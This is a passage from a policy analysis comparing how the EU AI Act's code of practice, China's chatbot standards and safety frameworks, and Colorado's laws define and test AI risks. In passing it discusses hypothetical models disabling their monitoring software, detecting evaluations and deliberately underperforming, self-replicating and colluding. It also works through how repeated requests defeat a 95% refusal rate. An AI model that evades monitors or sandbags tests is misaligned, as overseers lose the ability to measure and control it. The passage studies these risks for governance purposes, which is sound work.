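A model's reach can bring it into the scheme, but reach alone cannot make a risk systemic, because Article 3(65) still requires the risk to be specific to high capabilities. The provider of a widely used model with unremarkable capabilities could therefore have a duty to assess systemic risks but very few risks that qualify.

The experts who wrote the EU's code of practice assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of part of the code, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to raise or supplement it. France and Germany also wanted to raise it, but to ease the burden on local firms, as the journalist Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI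 model threshold* (2025). A higher threshold would therefore suit both people who want regulators to concentrate on the most dangerous models and governments that want less regulation at home.

Article 51 obliges the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among that year's priorities and set aside work on the other criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission still had not committed to a change in April 2026, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus had amended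 much of the rest of the Act.

### From five types of risk to a fixed list

Article 55 does not tell a provider which systemic risks to look for, but the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) does, in its chapter on safety and security. The Commission published the chapter in July 2025. Its authors are independent experts whom the Commission appointed as chairs and vice-chairs. Signing the Code is voluntary and is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act.

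The Code starts from five broad types of risk, one for each interest that Article 3(65) names: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include major accidents, the concentration of power, and risks to privacy, non-discrimination and animal welfare.

It then sorts the sources of risk into three groups. The first contains 14 capabilities, such as operating autonomously or automating AI research. The second contains ten propensities, including misalignment with human intent, discriminatory bias and "colluding" with other AI systems. The third covers affordances, meaning what a model's surroundings allow it to do, and other circumstances such as the number of users. For example, the ability to find a flaw in a bank's software is a capability, a tendency to attack the bank without being asked is a propensity, and an internet connection is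 an affordance.

A signatory identifies systemic risks in two ways. Part of the work is an open search:

1. It compiles a list of possible risks from the five types. It has to take account of research, data from models already in use, and information about serious incidents and near misses.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list.
3. It decides which of them are systemic.

The signatory must also assess four "specified" risks, whatever the search turns up.

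The difference matters for a harm like biased hiring. Suppose employers use a large model to screen CVs. Non-discrimination is one of the examples the provider must draw on, so this risk should appear on its list in step 1. In step 2 the provider compares the risk with three "essential characteristics", which repeat the conditions in Article 3(65). One is that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Older and smaller models can also mark down applicants with foreign names, so the provider may reasonably decide that the risk doesn't meet this condition and end the analysis there. Another provider might argue that the risk does meet it, because employers hand over entire hiring processes only to the newest models. A provider cannot end the analysis this way for the four specified risks.

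### The four risks and who causes them

The Code's definitions are fairly long, but the core of each is short.

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks** come from enabling attacks or accidents with such materials, for instance by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors".
- **Loss of control** is the risk of humans no longer being able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
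- **Cyber offence** covers "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model might help by finding flaws in software automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation** is the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

Apart from loss of control, these definitions mostly assume that someone deliberately uses the model as a tool to do harm. The victims are the public, and the provider can intervene by training the model to refuse, filtering its output or restricting who may use it. This theory of harm suits providers because they can test whether a model gives an attacker useful help, then test again after adding safeguards.

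Loss of control can occur without a malicious user. According to the Code, it may emerge from misalignment, deception, self-replication, power-seeking or a model's own work on building other AI systems. Emergent agency fits best in EU law under this risk, though the definition refers to "a model" in the singular. Suppose several hundred agents, each easy to switch off, pass information to one another and together do something that nobody ordered. The Code lists collusion and conflict between models among the sources of risk, so an assessor has grounds to consider such a case, but it is debatable whether people have lost control of "a model".

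Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act tacitly assumes a system with clear boundaries and a fairly stable risk profile, an assumption that fits agents poorly. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring signatories to assess risk throughout a model's life, including during development. Their evaluations must include open-ended tests for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties", so a company that only ran a fixed set of questions would not comply.

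### Tiers defined by capability

Before releasing a model, a signatory must decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, Measure 4.1 requires the signatory to set tiers that "are measurable" and "defined in terms of model capabilities", including at least one that the model has not reached. The signatory may add propensities, risk estimates or other measures, but cannot use them instead of capabilities. For any other systemic risk, it may use different criteria if tiers do not suit that risk.

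Under Measure 3.4, a risk estimate can be a number, a level such as "moderate", or a combination such as an unlikely event with a high impact.

Capability tiers work reasonably well for biological weapons. A company can give one group of novices the model and another group a search engine, ask both to plan a laboratory procedure, and define a tier by a certain difference between the groups' results. The Code lists such "human uplift studies" among its methods.

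They work less well for loss of control, where the danger depends on both what a model can do and what it tries to do. Suppose model A tries to disable its monitoring software once in a million tasks and succeeds in nine attempts out of ten, while model B tries once in a thousand tasks and succeeds in one attempt out of ten.

successes per million tasks = attempts per million tasks × chance of success

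For A this is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, and for B it is 1,000 × 0.1 = 100. B escapes its monitor over a hundred times as often as A, even though A belongs in the higher capability tier.

Starting with capabilities is still reasonable, because a model that cannot copy itself to another server will not do so, whatever its tendencies. Testers can order a model to try something and watch the result, whereas a rare tendency might not appear in ten thousand tests. A model may also behave well because it has recognised the test. This problem can affect capability tests too, and the Code's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. Signatories must leave a safety margin for such errors. But the case for capability tiers weakens once a model can escape, because its provider then has to rely on safeguards and evidence about the model's tendencies.

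Capability tiers hardly work for discrimination. Almost any model that can read a CV can discriminate, so no capability level is low enough to keep employers safe. A provider could measure the difference in how often the model shortlists equally qualified men and women, but that difference is a propensity rather than a capability. The drafters could not easily add a risk of this kind to the fixed list without also changing the rule on tiers.

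### How the list changed between drafts

The experts published three drafts before the final Code, and large-scale discrimination was on the required list in two of them.

| Version | Risks that every signatory had to treat as systemic | Large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; discrimination | Required |
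| December 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Required |
| March 2025 | The four risks in the final Code | Optional |
| July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | An example to draw on in the open search |

The November draft, which the European Commission issued for comment, listed automated AI research as a separate risk. In December, the drafters made it part of the risk of losing oversight. The November list ended with open questions, including how to treat sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent. The final Code includes both among its examples for the open search, and a year later the Digital Omnibus banned AI systems that produce them.

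The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, explains how its drafters chose the risks. They considered the conditions in Article 3(65), how fast and how reversible the harm would be, and three practical matters: whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether model providers could meaningfully assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how to assess parts of it. The last two are close to tests of tractability, in the sense of whether a risk can be measured.

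The resulting list included discrimination, described as "model propensities causing large-scale illegal discrimination", but left out intentional misuse and the lawful exercise of free expression. The draft also let companies define tiers by expected harm or harmful scenarios, so a risk defined by propensities fitted its rules.

By 11 March, when the European Commission released its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), discrimination had moved to a separate list of risks for "potential consideration". Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reports that this list had changed from "additional" to "optional", and that the drafters had required risk tiers only for the selected risks.

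The same article reports that a participant at a workshop for civil society groups spoke of the need to reduce requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovation. The meeting's rules kept speakers anonymous, so the remark does not establish why the drafters made the change. There was also a possible legal reason. According to *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), the March draft tied its selected risks closely to high-impact capabilities, which excluded risks to fundamental rights that do not come from a model's greater sophistication.

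The difficulty of testing for bias doesn't explain the change well, since the tests did not become harder between December and March. The stricter legal reading explains it better but leaves open why manipulation stayed on the list, given that a cheap model can also write propaganda. Manipulation probably stayed because a more capable model may well be more persuasive, while there is no obvious reason for it to be more biased.

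There is some evidence of lobbying. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* summarises an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that nearly half of the organisations invited to special workshops for model providers were US companies, while some 350 other organisations had restricted access to the process. The newsletter also reports the Commission's reply that everyone had an equal opportunity to take part, and Google's complaint that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Privileged access makes influence more plausible, but the newsletter's summary does not connect any company's objection to the removal of discrimination as a named risk.

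### The argument over fundamental rights

Both campaigners and industry had objected to the balance of the list even when it included discrimination. In December 2024, CDT said the November draft gave too little weight to "evidenced current risks to fundamental rights" and favoured theoretical safety risks whose likelihood was unclear. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also opposed the selected risks from the beginning. In its *EU AI Act* comments on the March draft, it said it hoped regular updates would let companies focus on more immediate concerns.

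The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) argues that if rights were made optional, outside assessors would examine only the risks a provider had chosen to identify, and providers could refuse to tell European companies that build on their models about any other risks. It also argues that the Code would be unfit as a model for technical standards.

The Act's text gives the critics considerable support. Article 3(65) names fundamental rights, and Recital 110 lists the dangers that international approaches had identified by the time the Act passed. These include weapons, cyberattacks and problems of control, but also "harmful bias and discrimination", threats to privacy and disinformation. The Code cites this recital as part of the basis for its four specified risks, so the recital cannot by itself explain why only some of the dangers it lists became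 compulsory.

The case for a short list rests on the word "specific". If the Act limits systemic risk to risks specific to the most advanced models, and a code of practice may only spell out duties already in the Act, then drafters cannot add a harm merely because it is serious. In their statement, the chairs similarly asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to those models. A paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, argues more broadly that provisions going beyond the Act would use up "finite risk management resources" without clear added value. Time a team spends testing for bias, for instance, is not available for testing whether a model helps with nerve agents.

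Other laws deal with discrimination, and the Code expressly leaves them in force. An employer who rejects women because they are women breaks equality law whether or not software is involved. From December 2027, Annex III adds duties for providers of hiring tools, but these duties don't cover a general-purpose agent whose provider consistently rules out its use in recruitment. For such an agent, a test of the underlying model might be the only check for bias that the AI Act could require.

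Such a test would be worth having, though it could not establish much about any particular employer. A model provider can swap the names on otherwise identical CVs and see whether the rankings change, so it is well placed to find a bias that appears in every product that uses the model. It is badly placed to judge the decisions made with the model because it cannot see the job description, the manager's instructions or what happens to the people the agent leaves out.

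The final Code moved slightly towards the critics' position. Signatories "will draw upon" the examples that include non-discrimination and privacy, and must set some criterion for every risk they identify as systemic. But companies still make the crucial decision, at least initially, about whether a rights risk counts as systemic.

### What the AI Office chose to buy

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, also needed its own tests. In spring 2025, while the Code was still in draft, it announced a €9.08 million tender for outside help in assessing risks and monitoring compliance. Four of the tender's six lots match the specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber offence, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Contractors on these lots would hold workshops on how harm might occur, develop evaluation tools, write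 a reference procedure for risk assessment, and monitor the risks.

The fifth lot covers the same work on "sociotechnical risks". The newsletter's summary does not define the term, but it usually refers to harms arising from how people and institutions use a technology, so it could include discrimination. The sixth lot funds software for evaluating AI agents across many benchmarks and is not tied to one kind of harm.

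The tender therefore covers one more category of harm than the Code's fixed list. The difference has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to commission its own evaluations of models, as Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* explains. The Office could now look for a bias that a provider had decided not to assess. But the tender does not oblige providers to run the same tests, and a company that signs the Code can still conclude that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk.

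## China's rules: a list of forbidden outputs with pass marks, and a wider framework without them

A company that runs a public chatbot in China has little choice but to test it for discrimination. The national standard for such services lists nine kinds of discriminatory content and calls for at least 50 test questions on each. The standard does not list loss of control, which every signatory of the EU's code must assess. Chinese regulators cover that danger in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a separate and much broader document with no legal force.

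### Thirty-one things an answer must not contain

The standard began as a technical document, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). TC260 is the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. An expanded version, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), became national standard GB/T 45654-2025 and took effect on 1 November 2025. Both contain the same 31 "safety risks", in five groups:

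- eight violations of "socialist core values", including inciting people to overthrow the state, encouraging separatism, promoting terrorism or pornography, and spreading false and harmful information
- nine kinds of discrimination, by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health, plus a catch-all
- five commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or revealing trade secrets
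- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation, invasion of privacy and danger to someone's physical or mental health
- two failings in sensitive services such as medical or financial information: grossly inaccurate content, and content that is no use to the user

"Risk" is an odd word for these entries, since nobody has to estimate a probability or a severity. Each one describes content that might appear in an answer or in training data, and a model fails a test question if its answer contains that content.

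Under these rules, harm occurs when a service shows the public something it should not. This idea comes from Chinese internet regulation. TC260 requires developers to filter "illegal and unhealthy information" out of training data, a term it took from earlier rules on online content, which name 11 illegal and 9 unhealthy types. In the first group, the victim is usually the state or social order, and no particular person suffers when a chatbot "harms the image of the state". The third and fourth groups protect more familiar victims, such as a company whose secrets leak or a person whose face appears in an advertisement.

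The standard regulates services that companies offer to the public, so it does not cover models that a laboratory uses only internally. It mainly targets services with "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities". Providers of such services must assess their security and file with the authorities under the Interim Measures of July 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued these binding rules on generative AI with six other government bodies. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the 2024 document as the benchmark for the assessment that Article 17 of the Measures requires.

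A chatbot that millions of people ask about the news plainly meets this trigger, but a model that designs proteins for a few dozen laboratories probably doesn't, no matter how dangerous some of the proteins might be.

The "T" in GB/T means the standard is recommended, so most of its force comes from the filing process. Under the 2024 version, providers are to submit an assessment report when they file, signed by those responsible for the company, for safety and for legal matters.

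### How a model passes

The company writes the test itself. It needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which it must update every month and which must cover every language and medium the service offers. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20:

17 × 50 + 14 × 20 = 850 + 280 = 1,130

The company can spread the remaining 870 questions over the risks as it likes. Three quarters of the prescribed questions concern political content, other content offensive to public order, or discrimination.

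The company also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and at least 500 that it should not refuse. It then draws random samples from all three banks and checks samples of its training data. The pass marks in GB/T 45654-2025 are these:

| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
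| Answers, by keyword or classifier | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% clean |
| Training data, by keyword or classifier | 10% of the data | At least 98% clean |

The 2024 document has the same pass marks, but it counts the keyword check and the classifier check on answers as separate tests. In the 2025 standard, only the 90% mark for answers is in the main text, while the refusal rates and question bank sizes are in an appendix of reference methods.

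Without the limit on refusals, a model that refused everything would score 100% on the first three tests, because a refusal contains none of the 31 risks. The questions a model should not refuse must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. So a developer can't pass by making the model refuse every political question, and has to train it to give answers that the authorities accept.

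Suppose a company finds forbidden content in 62 of 1,000 answers checked by hand and in 71 of 1,000 checked automatically. The model scores 93.8% and 92.9%, both above the 90% pass mark. It also refuses 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse (97%). But it fails because it refuses 24 of the 300 harmless questions (8%).

The developers retrain the model to refuse less often. It now refuses only 12 harmless questions (4%), but it also refuses only 282 of the questions it should refuse (94%). That is three short of the 285 required, so it fails again. A third version refuses 287 of the questions it should refuse and 14 harmless ones, and passes both refusal tests. The company would still have to repeat the tests of the model's answers, because retraining may have changed those too.

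### What the percentages leave open

The 90% pass mark applies to all the questions together, with no minimum for each risk. A model could therefore pass even if it produced separatist propaganda whenever a test question invited it, provided it was otherwise perfect. If the bank has 2,000 questions, 50 of them about separatism, a sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of those. The model fails them all and scores 97.5%. If 20 of the 500 questions it should refuse are about separatism, a sample of 300 will include about 12 of those, and the model passes that test too, with 96%, although a Chinese regulator would be very unlikely to approve it.

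The result also depends on how hard the questions are. GB/T 45654-2025 defines a bank of risk questions as one "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs". This rules out a test that the model could not fail, but the standard doesn't specify how often the questions should produce such outputs. Two companies could therefore test the same chatbot and report 99% and 85%, whereas two laboratories that measure aflatoxin in the same peanuts should get about the same figure.

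A service that misses a pass mark may still reach the market. Under TC260's 2024 rules, a provider that falls short on some points explains why, describes its plan for meeting them, and reports that it has "partially" met the requirements. The authorities then decide what to do with the filing. According to an introductory note to the English translation of the 2025 standard, it is doubtful that regulators can enforce the stricter measures, because competition in the Chinese AI industry is fierce and companies replace their models quickly.

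A tolerated failure rate makes sense for harms that are individually small and add up, such as rude remarks about people from a particular province. It makes much less sense where one success is enough. Suppose a model refuses a question about a nerve agent 95% of the time, and each attempt is independent of the last. Someone who asks 20 times gets an answer with a probability of

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

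The 2024 document partly limits this by having providers act against a user, such as by suspending service, after three forbidden requests in a row or five in a day. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds would be about 23%. The 2025 standard keeps the rule but lets each provider set the number of requests. Suspension would not stop someone who opens a second account under either version.

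The tests for discrimination are weak in a different way, because they examine the content of each answer separately. An agent that ranks job applicants may return only ten names, and no single list of names is discriminatory content. The bias shows only when someone compares many lists, which the standard does not require. A Chinese provider may therefore test its model on 450 questions about discrimination without learning whether the model would treat applicants fairly.

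### A sentence about deception and weapons

The general provisions of the 2024 document also mention more extreme dangers. They tell providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that can deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to focus on the use of generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

TC260 set no test for this sentence. It required the assessment to cover chapters 5 to 8, and the sentence is in chapter 4, so a company could file a complete report and meet every requirement in it without mentioning self-replication.

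The sentence is missing from GB/T 45654-2025, which has no chapter of general provisions. The reason may be the new standard's format, which gives each requirement an evaluation method, an expected result and a rule for judging compliance. It is hard to specify an expected result for a duty to "pay close attention". Some dangerous answers might still fall under other entries, such as promoting terrorism or endangering someone's health. But the test would assess each answer separately, so it would not show whether a model could help someone through months of laboratory work.

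Difficulty of testing is a poor explanation for why the rules omit malware. A tester can ask a model for a program that encrypts a stranger's files and check whether it works, which is easier than judging whether an essay harms the national image. The authorities made national image testable by telling companies to write 50 questions about it and draw up criteria for marking the answers. They didn't need scientific agreement about the harm, because the state decides what counts as a violation. The resulting percentage measures how often a model breaks the rule, but not how much damage this does to social order.

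Regulators' priorities and existing rules explain the list better than measurability does. Regulators had been removing forbidden content from websites for years and already had definitions, keywords and trained staff. Measurability also mattered because single answers are easy to sample, but regulators decided to control the content in the first group before it was measured.

### Framework 2.0 and its entries on loss of control

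TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025, under the guidance of the CAC. Companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed to it. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, Sheehan and Singer (2025) count nearly thirty risks in the framework and stress that it is not a binding regulatory document.

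SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes the framework's three classes of risk. Inherent risks, such as flaws in an algorithm, come from the technology itself. Application risks come from its use. Derivative risks are wider effects on society and the environment, such as lost jobs and heavy energy use. Framework 2.0 was the first version to class them separately.

*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, reproduces the entry on loss of control. According to the entry, AI might undergo "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", after which it could acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humanity for control.

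Parts of this can be tested. For example, an evaluator can give a model access to a server and see whether it can copy itself to another. There is no agreed test for self-awareness, but the danger does not depend on it. A program that copies itself to pursue a badly chosen goal is no easier to stop if it lacks self-awareness. Like the definition in the EU's code, the entry describes a single AI and fits a group of interacting agents poorly.

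A separate entry covers weapons. Training data includes basic theory about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and a model that can also look things up might help terrorists design or make them. The framework calls this "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities", so the Chinese word *shikong* covers both humans losing control of an AI and the state losing control of knowledge. According to Tsinghua CISS, Chinese literature had no established definition of the term as applied to AI. The glossary's proposed definition includes any system that fails to operate in line with human objectives. That would include a satnav that gives wrong directions, and nobody could set a sensible threshold for a category that wide.

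The framework recommends countermeasures for the risks it lists. For weapons, developers should keep sensitive data from weapons-related fields out of training. Sheehan and Singer report that, for loss of control, it recommends that humans keep the final decision at critical stages and that systems have "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

The official English version of the framework also states that developers "will be required to conduct regular testing" for a potential risk of loss of control. The Chinese sentence has developers test regularly but contains no word for "required". Neither version specifies which test to use, what result would be too dangerous, or what would happen to a model that produced it. A company that never ran a test would break no rule in the framework, although a regulator might still look into it.

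### Five levels of risk

Framework 2.0 does make a start on something more exact by grading risk on five levels, from low to "extremely serious". The level depends on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. A weak chatbot that recommends films to a few thousand people would presumably rank near the bottom, and a highly capable agent that helps run a national power grid near the top.

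Like the EU's scheme, this one weighs both use and capability, but it attaches no duties to its levels. Sheehan and Singer describe it as high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and note that its drafters want each sector's regulators to adapt it. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal grading standard.

Two of the three factors concern how people apply a system, so the scheme is poorly suited to a laboratory's unreleased model, which has few users and perhaps no application yet. If it is also the company's most capable model so far, it may be the most likely to escape control, yet a grader could assess it only by its intelligence. The factors do not include how the model tends to behave.

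### The position in late 2026

Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. TC260 again led the work under the CAC's guidance, with research institutes and companies taking part, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The new version focuses much more on agents. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that dangers in cyberspace are spreading into the physical world. It also warns that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, and raises the question of whether people will be able to foresee and control how fast and in what direction the technology develops.

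This view of harm differs from the one behind the 31 risks, because an agent could delete a hospital's records without writing a forbidden sentence. Separate appendices to Framework 3.0 cover how to manage the risks of agents, principles for grading risk, and trustworthy AI. The main text proposes "sandboxes", trials in which regulators could watch new systems.

Framework 3.0 isn't mandatory either. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law calls it a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies, and says that companies that follow it will earn more trust from their customers. It carries more weight than ordinary advice because Chinese companies have good reason to care what standard the CAC measures them against. But while companies must file a report on political content before they can launch a service, they don't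 have to file one on loss of control.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, a binding statute in force since 1 January 2026, has a new article that commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article gives regulators a legal basis for later rules, but it doesn't name any frontier risks or set any tests for developers.

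The CAC's December 2025 draft rules on human-like interactive AI covered services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. Emotional dependence is difficult to measure, but regulators can still act on it by requiring something easy to check, such as the draft's reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The draft would also have required a human to take over the conversation when a user expressed an intention to commit suicide. It called for a security assessment once a service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

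Two hours is a rough proxy, since some people will use a companion for three hours without ill effect and others will come to depend on one they talk to for twenty minutes every night. But the draft turned a broad worry into duties an inspector could verify. A companion chatbot that falls outside the EU AI Act's high-risk list would have faced considerably more demands in China.

Rules on agents were at an earlier stage. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reported in September that the government was turning its principles into concrete rules for agents, including some to ensure that users keep the authority to decide what an agent does. In July, TC260 had opened a two-week consultation on security guidelines for AI browsers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on AI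 Browser Security Practice* (2026). A user's authority over an agent is fairly easy to check, because an inspector can see whether the program asks before it spends money.

### Content control or frontier safety

Sheehan and Singer regard control over politically sensitive content as "the core driver" of China's binding AI rules up to 2025, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns, and they did not expect that to change. The question banks are consistent with their view on politics, but they include as many questions per risk on discrimination as on subversion, which gives discrimination a larger role than Sheehan and Singer's description suggests.

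*China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, is more sceptical about policy beyond content. It reports that the government had grown cautious after an early wave of enthusiasm, and that academic debates had little influence on what officials did. On this reading, the CAC had not rushed to issue new binding law after its rules on generative AI, and used the yearly framework to keep its influence in the meantime.

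Others see a real change. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considers the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important updates in Framework 2.0 because it brought existential risks into policy. Hong is also listed among the drafters of the 2024 standard, so there is some overlap between the people who write about catastrophic risks and those who set the tests for forbidden outputs. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call the founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association a "pivotal moment" for the country's governance of frontier AI. Geopolitechs, however, expected a newer international organisation to replace the association as China's main body for AI safety.

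These views conflict less than they seem to, because one side mostly describes binding rules and the other describes what experts and officials worry about. They disagree about whether those worries will become rules. Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster than the United States had with NIST's. Their precedent was Framework 1.0. TC260 published a draft plan for standards four months after it, and regulators had put some of the planned standards on labelling AI-generated content into effect by the time Framework 2.0 appeared.

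Labelling was an easy first case, however, because a regulator can see whether a video carries a label, and labels help the authorities control information, which they already wanted to do. Loss of control is harder to check for, and preventing it does less to serve the authorities' existing goals, although the party has its own reasons to fear an AI that nobody can command. Sheehan and Singer also judged that China was giving more weight to development than to risk, in both words and practice. In Framework 3.0, TC260 still described promoting innovation as the "first priority", a few lines after asking whether AI might escape human control.

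## Colorado and New York City: discrimination in decisions about individuals

China's chatbot tests assess each answer separately, so they do not compare how a model treats men and women. Colorado and New York City each built a law around that comparison. Lawmakers in both places saw the harm of AI as an identifiable person losing an opportunity, such as a job, because of a protected trait such as race or sex. The harm comes from a single decision, and it becomes visible when someone compares that person's group with another.

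### The Colorado act of 2024

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's SB 24-205 on 17 May 2024. The House had passed it 41 to 22, and the Senate had given its final approval 28 to 7, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines "algorithmic discrimination" as any condition in which the use of an AI system "results in an unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected trait. It names twelve traits, including age, disability, race, sex and limited proficiency in English. US law distinguishes treatment from impact. An employer who rejects a woman because she is a woman engages in unlawful differential treatment. A minimum height requirement applies to all applicants but excludes far more women than men, and that impact can be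 unlawful if the job doesn't require tall people.

A "consequential decision" is one that significantly affects whether, or on what terms, someone gets education, work, credit, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. An AI system was high-risk if, when deployed, it made such a decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one.

Colorado's high-risk category therefore depended mainly on how people used the system, rather than on the provider's declared purpose, as in the EU. If a manager had told a general-purpose agent to pick ten applicants from 300 CVs, the employer would have been using a high-risk system in Colorado, even if the agent's provider had consistently ruled out recruitment. The agent's developer was responsible only for "intended and contracted uses".

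Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of discrimination. Reasonable care, a standard from negligence law, is roughly what a sensible company would do in the circumstances, and it doesn't guarantee that discrimination is prevented. A company that took the steps listed in the act was presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

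An employer's main steps were to run a risk management programme, complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial modification, and check annually that the system wasn't discriminating. An impact assessment had to describe the system's purpose and data, analyse any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and explain what the employer had done about it. It also had to list "any metrics used" to evaluate performance, but the act didn't prescribe any. An employer could therefore have completed every section without counting how many women its tool rejected, although it might have struggled to show reasonable care.

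Lobbying shaped some of the exemptions. Insurers already subject to Colorado's insurance rules on algorithms counted as fully compliant. The law firm Hall & Evans reports in its *2024 End of Session Report CO Property Casualty Insurance* (2024) that it and other industry lobbyists "succeeded in exempting most of the insurance industry". They argued, reasonably, that two regulators would otherwise be supervising the same use of data. The exemption had little to do with how manageable the harm was, since discrimination is no harder to measure in insurance than in hiring.

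### From delay to repeal

Governor Polis signed the act "with reservations". According to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026), he warned in a letter of a complex compliance regime and a patchwork of state laws that could hamper innovation. Business groups had made similar complaints. The Denver Chamber opposed the bill, won several amendments, and still worried about the effect on existing companies, according to its *2024 End of Session Report* (2024).

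Legislators considered several changes to the act at a special session in 2025, but Government Technology reports that they agreed only to delay the start of its duties from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Another bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems*, would have redefined algorithmic discrimination as the use of AI in a way that violates existing anti-discrimination law.

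In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act. It argued that "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, according to CFO Dive. A federal court temporarily barred enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May, and it had passed both chambers by 9 May (FastDemocracy, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Polis signed it on 14 May, before the old act had required any company to carry out an impact assessment.

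### What companies must do from January 2027

The new act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It drops the term "algorithmic discrimination" and regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. The table compares the main duties in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* with those it replaced.

| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
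|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Run a risk programme and assess impact yearly | Deployers | Dropped |
| Report discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Document the system for deployers | Included tests for discrimination | Covers uses, training data and known limits |
| Tell people about the software beforehand | Direct notice where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
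| Explain an unfavourable decision | The principal reasons for it | The decision and the software's role in it, within 30 days |
| Correct wrong personal data | Yes | Yes, but not scores or predictions |
| Offer human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

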